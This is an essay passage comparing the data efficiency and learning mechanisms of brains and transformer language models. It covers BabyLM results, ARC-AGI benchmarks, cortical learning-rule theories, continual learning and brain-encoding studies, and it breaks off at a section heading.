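Language is a hard case because nobody can give a model everything a child experiences, but researchers can get closer with animals. Newborn chicks quickly learn to recognise objects, even when raised in a chamber where a screen shows them only one object from a few angles. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, recreated such a chamber in a video-game engine and recorded what a chick moving around it would see. They trained vision transformers on these images. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The networks learned without labels, by treating views close together in time as views of the same thing. They then recognised the object from new angles, as the chicks had.

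This is the clearest evidence against a general data advantage for brains, but it covers only recognising a single object, which is much simpler than learning a language. A chick's brain also has to learn to walk and feed at the same time.

DeepMind's early programs for Atari video games needed the equivalent of weeks of continuous play, while the human testers who set the standard had about two hours of practice. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, trained their program EfficientZero on two hours of play in each of 26 games. Its mean score was 194% of the human score, and its median was 109%. The network started with random weights, while the testers had seen doors, ladders and falling objects all their lives. The program learned to predict what would happen in the game, used the predictions to plan, and trained on its recorded play many times. The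 26 games didn't include Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player can go a long time without earning any points.

People do much worse at games when they can't use what they already know. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) made a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids hazards and collects a key. They redrew it in several ways, for example by replacing familiar objects with meaningless patterns. People finished the original in about two minutes, but some versions took them over 20 minutes. A learning program needed millions of actions to solve the original, yet most of the changes barely affected its performance. So people's speed came largely from knowing how such worlds usually work. People learned even the altered games faster than the program did, but they hadn't lost all their knowledge. They could still plan, remember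 where they had been and guess that the game had a goal.

The same problem affects a popular example about driving. *35 Thoughts* points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars had logged millions of hours by 2025 and were still working up to motorways and snow. But a 16-year-old has already spent over 90,000 waking hours seeing and moving around. Waymo's total is still much larger, but it measures how much its cars have driven, not how much experience they would need to match a new driver.

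### Learning from the prompt

A trained language model can also learn from its prompt. One demanding test is translating into Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Aycock and colleagues later found that most of the benefit came from the translated examples, and little from the book's explanations of grammar. This makes the model seem less like a student working through a textbook, but it still used new information quickly.

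*35 Thoughts* raises the objection that a prompt may only remind a model of ideas from its training. Its evidence was that language models struggled with ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. That evidence is out of date, since the best models now solve about 98% of the original set.

A better objection is that models need a lot of text before they can learn from a prompt. This ability depends partly on induction heads, parts of attention layers that find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy what came after it. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which these appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is four to nine times the language in Frank's upper estimate for a 20-year-old. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, who organise the 2026 BabyLM competition, say in *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026) that it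 is still hard to get models of this size to learn from a prompt. Young children who have heard tens of millions of words can follow instructions for a game they have never played.

The gap is small or absent for recognising an object and for many Atari games, moderate for basic grammar, and large for asking questions, knowing how the world works and following new instructions. Any explanation should account for these differences, which a single number such as 100,000 doesn't show.

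### Seeing, hearing and touching

One explanation is that people have far more data than a count of words suggests. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has about 420 million waking seconds in 20 years. Image models often represent a picture with a few hundred tokens. At one picture per second and 250 tokens per picture, sight would supply

420 million × 250 ≈ 105 billion tokens

or about 180 times as much as the language in Frank's upper estimate. It is still only 1/140 of 15 trillion. Gwern argues that even this comparison flatters the senses, since so much of what people see is repetition.

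The BabyLM competition has so far shown no benefit from training on images as well as text. According to Choshen and colleagues, no entry that did so beat the organisers' baselines, and so few people entered that the 2026 competition has no separate track for such models. This is weak evidence against the idea that sensory input helps people learn from less data, because the images were captioned photographs rather than a child's continuous view, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the image data they supplied may have held entrants back.

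Blind and deaf people are a more direct test. Gwern says they often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, though he gives no source. The language of blind children is better documented. Landau and Gleitman's *Language and Experience* (1985) found that they learn to talk with only modest delays and use words such as "look" and "see" sensibly. If sight supplied most of the useful data, losing it should do far more damage. Deaf children whose parents sign to them also learn language on roughly the usual schedule, but those without access to a language in their early years often have lasting difficulties, even if they see well.

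Neither group shows that the senses are unimportant in general. A blind child can still touch a cup, drop it and hear it break while someone says "cup". No child has learned language from text alone, as a transformer does. The lack of sensory experience probably helps to explain the models' poor knowledge of the world, but it is harder to see how sight would teach a child which verb to move in a question.

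### What evolution supplies

Children may also need less data because evolution has built useful knowledge or inclinations into their brains. Babies, for example, turn towards face-like patterns soon after birth. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that children also have an inborn grammar, because what they hear fits many possible sets of rules, yet they converge on the right one.

The size of the genome limits how detailed such knowledge can be. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four kinds and so worth two bits:

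3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits

or 750 megabytes. Divided among the neocortex's 150 trillion synapses, that is 0.00004 bits each, so genes can't set synaptic strengths one by one as training sets weights. A trillion-weight model that stores 2 bits per weight holds over 300 times as much information as the whole genome, much of which has nothing to do with the brain. For this reason, it is misleading to treat evolution as the brain's version of a language model's training.

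But inborn knowledge doesn't need much space. The genome's six billion bits are six times Landauer's estimate of everything an adult remembers. Genes could specify rules of growth, which parts of the brain connect, and what a baby finds interesting. A rule such as "attend to what other people are looking at" could greatly reduce how much experience a baby needs. *35 Thoughts* guesses that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of choices that evolution has refined, far more than the design of any AI system does.

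Language is harder to explain this way than vision or movement. Gwern notes that humans and other primates are genetically very similar, and that the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, or at most about 70 million bits, and most of these differences probably have no effect. So an inborn grammar would have to be compact or build on abilities that other apes share.

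The BabyLM results don't settle whether children need inborn grammatical rules. As Bazin and colleagues point out, models that reached human-level syntax on a child's supply of words would have shown that a learner can do without such rules. The models failed to reach that level, but another general-purpose learner might succeed.

### Choosing what to learn

Children can also ask questions, pick things up and repeat an experiment. In theory, this can save a lot of data. Suppose a learner wants to find the quietest audible setting on a volume dial with 1,000 settings. A learner who can choose which settings to try starts in the middle, discards half the range each time and finishes in about ten trials. One who gets settings at random has to wait until both settings next to the boundary have come up, which takes 1,500 trials on average.

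Gwern accepts that this kind of advantage could explain the entire gap, but he doubts that children use it well. They watch the same video hundreds of times, often explore a new game more or less at random, and have little control over what other people say to them.

Interaction seems to matter for language. *What exactly is Universal Grammar* cites studies of hearing children with deaf parents as evidence that exposure to speech alone isn't enough. BabyLM has tried a version of this in a track where models can learn from a teacher. In the most successful 2025 entry, the model continued a story and a larger model scored the result for coherence, readability and creativity. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry in the track beat the best models that learned from text alone. But scoring a model's output doesn't let the model choose what to learn from, so the idea remains largely untested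 for language.

### Replaying experience

Brains may learn more from each experience by replaying it. When a rat rests after running through a maze, cells in its hippocampus often fire in the same order as during the run, but much faster. Girardeau and colleagues showed in 2009 that interrupting the brain waves that accompany this replay during sleep slowed rats' learning of a maze. Machines can also gain a lot from replaying experience, as EfficientZero shows.

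Replay can't be the main reason that children need less data than language models, though, because the models replay their data too. BabyLM's organisers originally defended repeated passes through the text by saying that people can keep learning from their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has justified this assumption, and that a model with a perfect copy of 100 million words has a more orderly supply of language to replay than any child. If children remember only a small part of what they hear, they have less to replay.

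Brains might gain more by recombining memories than by repeating them. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, an article by one of the entrants, reports that recombining data can partly make up for having little of it. Kim and colleagues' gains with text from an ensemble also suggest this, but nobody knows how much less experience brains need because they recombine memories.

### A better learning rule

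If the other explanations aren't enough, the brain may have a better rule for changing its synapses. The main argument for this is that the other effects seem too small to account for the brain's advantage. A transformer can go through 50 million words ten times and still fail at questions that a five-year-old gets right. But Gwern's catapulting hypothesis would explain the advantage without a new rule.

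An argument by elimination is only as good as its list of alternatives, and here several of them could be working together. If sensory experience, inborn inclinations and choosing what to learn each cut the number of words a child needs by a factor of 20, together they would reduce that number by a factor of 8,000 without any change to the learning rule.

Design choices other than the learning rule also affect how much a model learns from the same text. Charpentier and colleagues used backpropagation to train GPT-2 and GPT-BERT, each with roughly 120 million weights, on ten passes through the same 100 million words. GPT-BERT, which learns to fill in blanks as well as predict the next word, averaged up to 63.0 on the language tests, compared with 55.4 for GPT-2.

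The chick and Atari results are direct evidence against a general advantage in the brain's learning rule, since networks trained by backpropagation matched brains in both. Nobody has yet shown that a proposed brain-like rule needs less data than backpropagation on a large task. The brain's rule could still be better at the kind of learning that language and reasoning require. To test that, researchers would need to use backpropagation to train a network on something close to a child's whole experience, including acting and getting answers. If the network still learned far less than a child, the case that the brain has a better rule would be much stronger.

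### Unfamiliar games

Trained models have recently become much faster at learning new tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests this directly. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the rules and how to win by experimenting. People can solve all of them. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, and on 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

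The 62.7% score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with the same weights and a different harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context during a long game. Much of Astra's apparent inability to learn was therefore a problem with keeping track of earlier moves, which the second harness fixed.

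These results count against the strong claim that transformers can never learn an unfamiliar task as people do. The score rose from 0.50% in March to 62.7% six months later, which is hard to explain if the first score reflected a missing ability. The results are much less relevant to the weak claim, that brains need less data. Before its first move in a new game, a current model has typically trained on trillions of tokens, and developers can add practice on similar games. The moves it makes in the new game add very little to that training data.

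People also bring earlier learning to the games, so the comparison is a fair test of what each can do now, but not of how each learned to do it. An adult needs about half a billion tokens of language and 20 years of seeing and doing to become good at new games, while a model trained on 8 trillion tokens or more uses at least 15,000 times as much text. EfficientZero, which started with random weights, is a better guide to how efficiently backpropagation learns, although it learned one game at a time and could do nothing else.

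## Which mechanisms does the brain have that transformers lack?

If brains learn more from each experience than transformers do, Steven Byrnes thinks the cortex is responsible. In 2025, he made the bold claim that the whole cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random connections and works much the same way everywhere. He calls this algorithm the "secret sauce of human intelligence", though nobody has discovered it yet. He expects AI that uses it to be far more capable than language models, with perhaps a thousandth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

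### Byrnes's case for an undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes starts with the anatomy of the cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units. Each unit has roughly six layers of tissue, and each layer has its own types of neuron and pattern of connections. Areas for sight, hearing and language all follow this plan. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that these areas run the same procedure on different inputs. Around 2000, Mriganka Sur and colleagues at MIT described ferrets in which they had rerouted signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. Cells in the hearing area of the cortex came to respond to edges at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do.

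He thinks the algorithm is simple because the genome is small. Humans have about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify hair follicles and the rest of the body, so the algorithm must have a fairly short description. Yet the same brain design has produced science, computers and rockets without modification, though evolution never selected for them.

This limit still allows the brain's algorithm to be hundreds of times longer than a transformer's. The genome holds up to 750 megabytes, while the code that defines and trains a transformer takes well under one megabyte, excluding general software libraries. Several of Byrnes's readers objected that brains look messier than language models, not simpler.

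His evidence that the algorithm is powerful comes from what people do without help. People get better at operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without an engineer collecting training data first. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared language created one with its own grammar when schools brought them together. A language model that had never seen grammatical text would not start producing it. One reader countered with a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which small networks that had to cooperate in a simulated world developed symbols with consistent meanings. The symbols were much simpler than a human language, but the simulated world also contained much less to communicate about.

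Another reader pointed out that a brain is useless for science without years of teaching, and that no child who grew up in the wild became brilliant. Byrnes replied that bright, curious people with access to a library teach themselves to expert level and beyond. Both can be right, since people who learn from a library are still learning from others.

Byrnes argues that nobody has found such an algorithm because simple ideas can take a long time to discover. Researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data before Judea Pearl developed a fairly simple framework, and nobody put wheels on suitcases until long after they could have. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the cortex's six layers do, but the theories contradict one another and the simulations based on them are only toy models. These problems show that the algorithm is undiscovered, but they would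 also exist if the cortex were very complicated.

Several newer designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, process text quite differently from transformers but perform only about as well. To one of Byrnes's critics, this suggests that most gains come from scale and that there is no clever design left to find. But all these designs learn to predict text by backpropagation, so they may share a limit that comes from the training.

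Byrnes doesn't expect language models to ever found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year without human help. He declines to argue for this and says he could be wrong.

### The case for structures beneath the cortex

One of Byrnes's readers held the rival view that the cortex is much like a transformer and that people's advantage lies in the structures beneath it. This reader had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. If the reader is right, developers could add the missing parts to a language model instead of starting again.

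Marblestone similarly told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that researchers have neglected the brain's cost functions, though he called this a personal hunch. Asterisk's article goes further, arguing that modern AI has largely mastered architectures and learning rules but has barely explored training signals.

Byrnes came up with the division of the brain into learning and steering subsystems, so he doesn't think the cortex works alone. The disagreement is about which subsystem contains what AI lacks.

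### The brain's learning rule

Backpropagation works so well in machines that many researchers have asked whether brains use it. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, argued in 1989 that they almost certainly don't. The difficulty is in the backward pass. To find the error of a unit j, the computer takes the errors of the units that j feeds and multiplies them by the weights that connect them:

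δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) · Σₖ wⱼₖ δₖ

where wⱼₖ is the weight from j to a unit k in the next layer, δₖ is the error of k, aⱼ is the total input to j, and f′ is the slope of the unit's function f. A synapse carries signals in one direction, so sending the error back from k to j would take a second synapse of the same strength, and nothing obvious keeps the two equal. Errors can also be negative, while a neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes.

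Timing is another problem. A computer stores the activity of every unit and then pauses to run the backward pass, but a brain has to keep seeing and moving while it learns. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* lists this among the main obstacles to backpropagation in the brain and proposes a network that has separate neurons for errors and learns all the time.

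Some of these obstacles were smaller than they looked. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues trained a network by sending errors backwards through fixed random connections instead of copies of the forward weights. The network learned because the forward weights gradually adjusted to make the random feedback useful. But this method worked much less well than backpropagation on large sets of photographs. In a 2020 review, Lillicrap, Santoro, Hinton and colleagues suggested that neurons might not need a separate error signal. Feedback could raise or lower a neuron's activity, and that change could serve as the error.

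O'Reilly (2026) gives a detailed version of this idea in a preprint, *This is how the Neocortex Learns*. He proposes that the cortex makes a prediction and checks it about five times a second. In the first 100 milliseconds of each cycle, many fairly weak connections from the cortex produce a prediction in the thalamus, a relay station near the centre of the brain. In the next 100 milliseconds, a few very strong connections make the thalamus represent what actually happened. If the prediction was too low, activity rises from the first half of the cycle to the second. Because most connected areas of the cortex excite each other in both directions, the rise spreads back to the neurons that contributed to the prediction. Each synapse then strengthens if activity rose and weakens if it fell. O'Reilly suggests that two enzymes at the synapse make this comparison by responding to the same calcium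 signal at different speeds, with the fast one strengthening the synapse and the slow one weakening it.

He cites an experiment by Jang and colleagues (2026) on pairs of connected neurons outside the body. The group stimulated both cells for 100 milliseconds at either 25 or 50 pulses a second, then for another 100 milliseconds at either rate, and repeated the pattern ten times.

| First half | Second half | Effect on the synapse |
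|---:|---:|---|
| 25 per second | 50 per second | Strengthened |
| 50 per second | 25 per second | Weakened |
| 25 per second | 25 per second | No net change |
| 50 per second | 50 per second | No net change |

The last row conflicts with the traditional view that synapses strengthen when the cells on both sides are very active together, because that pattern had the most activity and the synapse stayed the same. The patterns in the first two rows had equal amounts of activity in a different order, and they produced opposite effects.

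O'Reilly concludes that no other theory accounts for cortical learning at every level, from mathematics to chemistry. He also argues that models with separate error neurons need strictly segregated pathways, and he sees no significant evidence for these in the cortex. However, he is assessing his own theory, and the experiment tested single synapses, so it doesn't show that errors in a living brain reach the right neurons several steps away.

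### Do neurons get individual error signals?

Backpropagation computes a separate change for each unit. A burst of dopamine that reaches thousands of neurons can't signal one to become more active and its neighbour less active. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, neuroscientists doubted that living circuits were precise enough to send individual neurons their own instructions. The idea was also hard to test, because nobody knows what a given neuron in a mouse should do to help the mouse succeed.

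Francioni, Tang and colleagues solved this in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025) by designing the task themselves. They picked two groups of four or five neurons, intermixed in a mouse's cortex, and linked their activity to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group rotated the pattern towards a target angle that earned a reward, and activity in the other rotated it away. They therefore knew which neurons should become more active and which less.

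Francioni's group recorded the cell bodies and distant dendrites of the same neurons. Much of the feedback from other brain areas arrives at these dendrites. By comparing the two recordings, the group found signals related to reward and error. The sign of these signals depended on the neuron's role in the task, and the signals predicted how its activity would change with training. The group later found that disturbing them with light impaired learning.

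This is good evidence that the cortex has teaching signals for individual neurons. It doesn't show that the brain uses backpropagation, since several other learning rules need such signals too. The task also involved fewer than a dozen neurons that directly affected the outcome, and it is much harder to work out which neurons caused an error in a network with many layers.

### Settling on the answer before changing the weights

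If the brain only approximates backpropagation, its learning rule is unlikely to explain an advantage over machines that compute the gradients exactly. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different rule, prospective configuration, that could explain one. Under this rule, the network first works out what its activity should have been and only then changes its weights.

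The paper's example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell fish. One day its ear is injured, so it can't hear the water, but it still smells the fish. The bear should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

Suppose that a hidden unit responds to the sight of the river and drives the expectations of both sound and smell, and that every weight and activity starts at 1. When the sound is missing, backpropagation attributes part of the error to the weight into the hidden unit. With a step size of 0.1, that weight and the weight from the hidden unit to the sound both fall to 0.9. The expected sound drops to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the expected smell also drops to 0.9, even though it was correct.

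Prospective configuration holds the outputs at what the bear experienced, 0 for sound and 1 for smell, and lets the hidden unit's activity h settle where it fits best with everything connected to it. This means finding the h that minimises

(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²

which is 2/3. The weights then move towards values that would have produced this activity. The weight into the hidden unit falls, as before, but the weight from the hidden unit to the smell rises to make up for it. With a step size of 0.3, the expected sound drops to 0.78 and the expected smell only to 0.96. The network learns slightly more about the sound than it did with backpropagation and does less than half as much damage to what it knew about the smell.

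Song and colleagues report that the method learns better than backpropagation in several situations that animals face, such as learning from one example at a time, and that it reproduces some odd results from experiments on people and rats. But they used small networks, and training a language model this way on ordinary chips would take a lot of computation, because the network's activity has to settle over many rounds for each example before any weight changes. The method is still the better candidate for a special learning rule, because it would let a learner take in new experience while disturbing less of what it had already learned.

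### Learning without forgetting

Developers freeze a model's weights after training mainly because further training can disturb what the model already knows. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this problem in 1989 by teaching a small network to add one to other numbers, then to add two. It lost the old sums almost as soon as it began learning the new ones. The same weights help store many facts, so adjusting them to improve one can damage others.

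Pre-training deals with this problem by mixing all the training examples together. A model that sees sums with one and sums with two in random order ends up with weights that work for both. A brain can't shuffle its experiences this way, because they come in the order that events happen.

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that brains solve this with two memory stores. The hippocampus records an event after a single exposure, in a pattern that overlaps little with other memories. Later it replays the event to the cortex, mixed with older ones, and the cortex changes its synapses a little each time. Evidence for two stores came from Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953 to treat epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he still remembered his childhood and could improve at new physical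 skills.

The division may not be that clear. O'Reilly reviews evidence that a strong signal to a neuron's outermost dendrites can quickly change its other synapses, including ones active up to several seconds earlier. Researchers have studied this mainly in the hippocampus but recently found something similar in the output neurons of the neocortex. These rapid changes seem to fade, at least in the hippocampus.

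A language model also has a fast store, its context window, and a slow one, its weights. The context window is the text that the model can attend to at once, and it takes in new information immediately without damaging the weights. The model lacks a way to transfer that information from the window to the weights. A window of a million tokens would hold less than two weeks of the language a growing child receives, by Frank's upper estimate. When a conversation ends, the model keeps nothing from it unless separate software saves some text.

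Researchers have tried several ways to supply the transfer:

- In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write its own study notes on a passage and then update its weights on them. Asked about the passages without being able to see them, it answered 47% of questions correctly, up from 33% before the updates. After many passages in a row, though, it began to forget the earlier ones.
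- Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta (2025) gave a model a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots that a new fact used much more than ordinary text did. Teaching new facts by updating all the weights cut the model's score on an older set of questions by 89%. With the selective method, the model learned as much and its score fell by only 11%.
- Google's Titans design, from around the start of 2025, includes a small network that changes its own weights while reading and changes them more when the text is surprising. It works like a larger and more flexible context window, but does not build up a permanent store across conversations.

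For years, models that solve ARC-AGI puzzles have changed their weights temporarily by training briefly on variations of a puzzle's examples before answering. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) describes this as more effective on these puzzles than leaving the weights fixed and putting the examples in the prompt. ARC Prize partly credits this kind of adaptation for the top scores in its 2024 and 2025 competitions.

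Transformers can learn during use, at least in experiments. But nobody has shown a large model that keeps learning for months and becomes steadily more competent without losing other skills, as a new employee would. Of the four differences considered here, this is probably where the gap in everyday performance is easiest to see.

### How many steps in a row?

Signals can circulate in the cortex, but they pass through a transformer's layers only once per token, which limits how many sequential steps the transformer can compute for each one.

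Suppose five cups each hide a different object, and someone swaps two cups at a time. The natural way to track the objects is to follow the swaps in order, one step per swap. A transformer that has to give the final arrangement immediately can take only as many sequential steps as it has layers, however many swaps there are.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal formalized this intuition in 2023, proving that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, as long as the number of components doesn't grow too fast with input length. Most experts believe that the cup problem lies outside this class, though nobody has proved it.

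The theorem is about inputs of unlimited length, so it is a weaker constraint on a particular model. A solver can combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then combine those in pairs, and so on. This halves the list each time, so twenty rounds are enough for a million swaps. A transformer with 100 layers should have enough depth for that, although training might not find the method.

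A transformer can also get around the limit by writing down its intermediate steps. If it writes the new arrangement after every swap, each step is easy, because the first layer can read the last arrangement when the model works out the next one. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that problems like the cups can be solved with a number of written steps proportional to the length of the input. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows the same way. Today's reasoning models work like this, writing long chains of thought before they answer.

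Brains also have time for only a short sequence of steps in quick tasks. A neuron needs several milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so recognising a face in half a second can involve only around 100 steps in a row, as the computer scientist Jerome Feldman pointed out in the 1980s. A large transformer applies about that many layers in one pass.

The more interesting difference is how much information passes from one round of processing to the next. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. Attention gives later tokens access to much more than that, but each layer can read only from the same layer at earlier tokens, so the top layer's output can reach the bottom layer only through the chosen token. In the cortex, a whole pattern of activity carries over. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in a language model with 3.5 billion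 weights that runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces a token. The model solved more reasoning problems when it repeated the block more times.

The cortex may use its loops for flexible prediction as well as for longer calculations. Marblestone suggested to Patel that any area of the cortex might be able to predict any part of its input from any other part. For example, a person can guess a word from the speaker's lips in a noisy room, or imagine the speaker's lips when hearing the word over the telephone. A language model mainly learns to predict the next token from those before it. Patel asked why developers couldn't train a model to fill in every kind of gap, and Marblestone agreed that this might be the answer. But he worried that a network learns to fill only the kinds of gap it was trained on. A system that infers the missing parts afresh could fill any kind, though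 nobody knows whether the cortex works this way.

### Rewards that evolution built in

Byrnes argues that learning to predict human text quickly gives a language model impressive abilities but makes it hard for the model to go far beyond what people already know. He thinks people don't learn mainly by imitation. If a friend says something puzzling, we ask what it means rather than start repeating it in similar situations. A closer comparison to human learning would be DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself instead of imitating experts.

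Developers now do some training of this kind by rewarding models for solving mathematics problems and passing software tests, which requires a way to check the answer but no human solution to copy. Byrnes doubts that this will be enough. One of his readers replied that such training should let models learn to solve problems that no person has solved, as long as a computer or an experiment can check the results.

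A person's rewards cover many things that nobody can check automatically, such as friendship, status and embarrassment. These rewards are hard to build in because genes can't specify which neurons will come to represent a colleague or a podcast. That depends on what the person learns.

Byrnes has proposed a solution, which Marblestone explained to Patel using the example of a spider. Circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus, which hardly change with experience, make you flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards your body. Another circuit learns to predict the flinch from activity elsewhere in the brain. Activity in neurons that have come to represent spiders is a good predictor, and these neurons also respond to the word "spider". When someone says that there is a spider on your back, the predictor becomes active and you react, even though nothing in the innate circuits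 represents spiders. Byrnes calls such predictors Thought Assessors and thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of them, for reactions such as laughing, crying and fleeing.

Several findings collected in Asterisk fit this account. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where most of the innate circuits are. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different signals to different compartments of a learning centre. Young songbirds memorise an adult's song, and when they practise, some of their dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to that song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress corrections to its song.

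The findings support the general idea that brains have many specialised rewards, some of which depend on what the animal has learned. They don't test Thought Assessors directly, and Asterisk describes the theory as "far from validated in its details". It is also unclear how much of human ability specialised rewards could explain. Squirrels bury nuts and people gossip because different things reward them, but squirrels also have a rich set of innate rewards and don't do mathematics. Marblestone suspects that evolution may have supplied a curriculum, which would help explain the difference. Different cost functions would switch on in different brain areas at different ages, so that each stage of learning prepares for the next.

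AI developers use a simple counterpart of a Thought Assessor. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a network to predict the choices, and reward a language model according to the predictions. The network can score answers that no person has rated, much as the flinch predictor responds to situations that never set off the original reflex. But it usually gives a finished answer a single score, whereas the brain may have hundreds of signals that operate all the time. Adding more signals wouldn't require a new architecture, but it's hard to know which ones to add.

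### A test of a brain-inspired design

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, claimed a large improvement from borrowing from the brain. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* describes a network (HRM) with only 27 million parameters. It has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, based on the idea that different levels of the brain work at different speeds. After training on about 1,000 examples per task, it solved difficult sudokus and mazes and scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The group presented it as a challenge to language models that reason in words.

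ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, checked the claim in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of puzzles, which the foundation considered impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The foundation then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, even though nobody had tuned its settings. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of its lead. Changing the number of fast and slow steps from the original design made the results worse.

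Most of the benefit came from a loop, covered only briefly in the paper, that feeds each draft answer back through the whole network for revision. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. The loop mattered more during training than when the model was answering. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both were limited to one pass for their answers.

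HRM's small training set is also less impressive than it sounds, because it included the example pairs from the same 400 puzzles used in the test, though not the answers HRM had to produce. When ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of the performance came from fitting the weights to each puzzle's own examples. The network receives a grid and a code number for the puzzle, and it has to learn during training which rule belongs to which number. It therefore can't solve a puzzle whose number wasn't in the training data, whereas a person can work out a new puzzle's rule from a few examples.

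Results on these puzzles are a weak guide to general ability. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) points out that the puzzle sets are small and varied, so many systems rely on altered copies of the puzzles or on assumptions their designers build in. HRM trained on up to 1,000 versions of each puzzle, made by rotating the grids or swapping colours, though ARC Prize found that 300 worked nearly as well.

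Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's later Tiny Recursive Model has no hierarchy but keeps the repeated revision. It uses a single network with about 7 million parameters, a quarter of HRM's size. ARC Prize lists its scores as about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

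## How alike are the computations in brains and transformers?

When ARC Prize replaced HRM's brain-inspired modules with an ordinary transformer, the score hardly fell, which is a small sign that the brain's design may not be special. Researchers can test this more directly by comparing activity in a trained network with activity in a living brain while both process the same sentences. If the two computed in very different ways, their activity should have little in common.

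Ohmae and Ohmae (2025), in *The brain-AI convergence*, make a broad case that brains and transformers compute in similar ways. They argue that the neocortex and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that holds most of its neurons, both learn a model of the world by predicting what will happen next and correcting their errors. They think the brain then uses this model to understand and to act, much as a network that has learned to predict text can also answer questions. They accept that some details differ. They say every layer of the cortex produces and uses its own prediction errors, while the network behind Google Translate in 2016 computed errors only at its output and sent them back through its layers. Their paper is a theoretical synthesis, and most of the direct evidence for the similarity comes from what neuroscientists call encoding studies.

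### How an encoding study works

A volunteer reads sentences in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which measures the level of oxygen in the blood in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, or voxels. The researchers give a language model the same sentences and record the activity of its units. In GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-weight OpenAI model from 2019, each layer supplies 1,600 numbers per sentence. For each voxel, the researchers then look for a set of coefficients c that turns these numbers x into the measured response y, by minimising

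Σ (y − c·x)² + λ‖c‖²

where the sum runs over the sentences. The second term keeps the coefficients small. Without it, 1,600 coefficients could fit a few hundred sentences perfectly by chance. Finally, the researchers use the coefficients to predict the responses to sentences they had set aside, and calculate the correlation between predicted and measured responses. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would be no better than guessing.

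The map is deliberately simple because a more flexible one could compute things that the language model never represented. The score would then reflect what the map can compute instead of what the model represents.

Even a perfect model of the brain would score well below 1, because scanners are noisy and people's minds wander. Researchers often estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, by measuring how well other people's brain activity predicts one volunteer's. They then divide the model's correlation by this ceiling, so a correlation of 0.1 with a ceiling of 0.2 gives a normalised score of 0.5.

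### A perfect score

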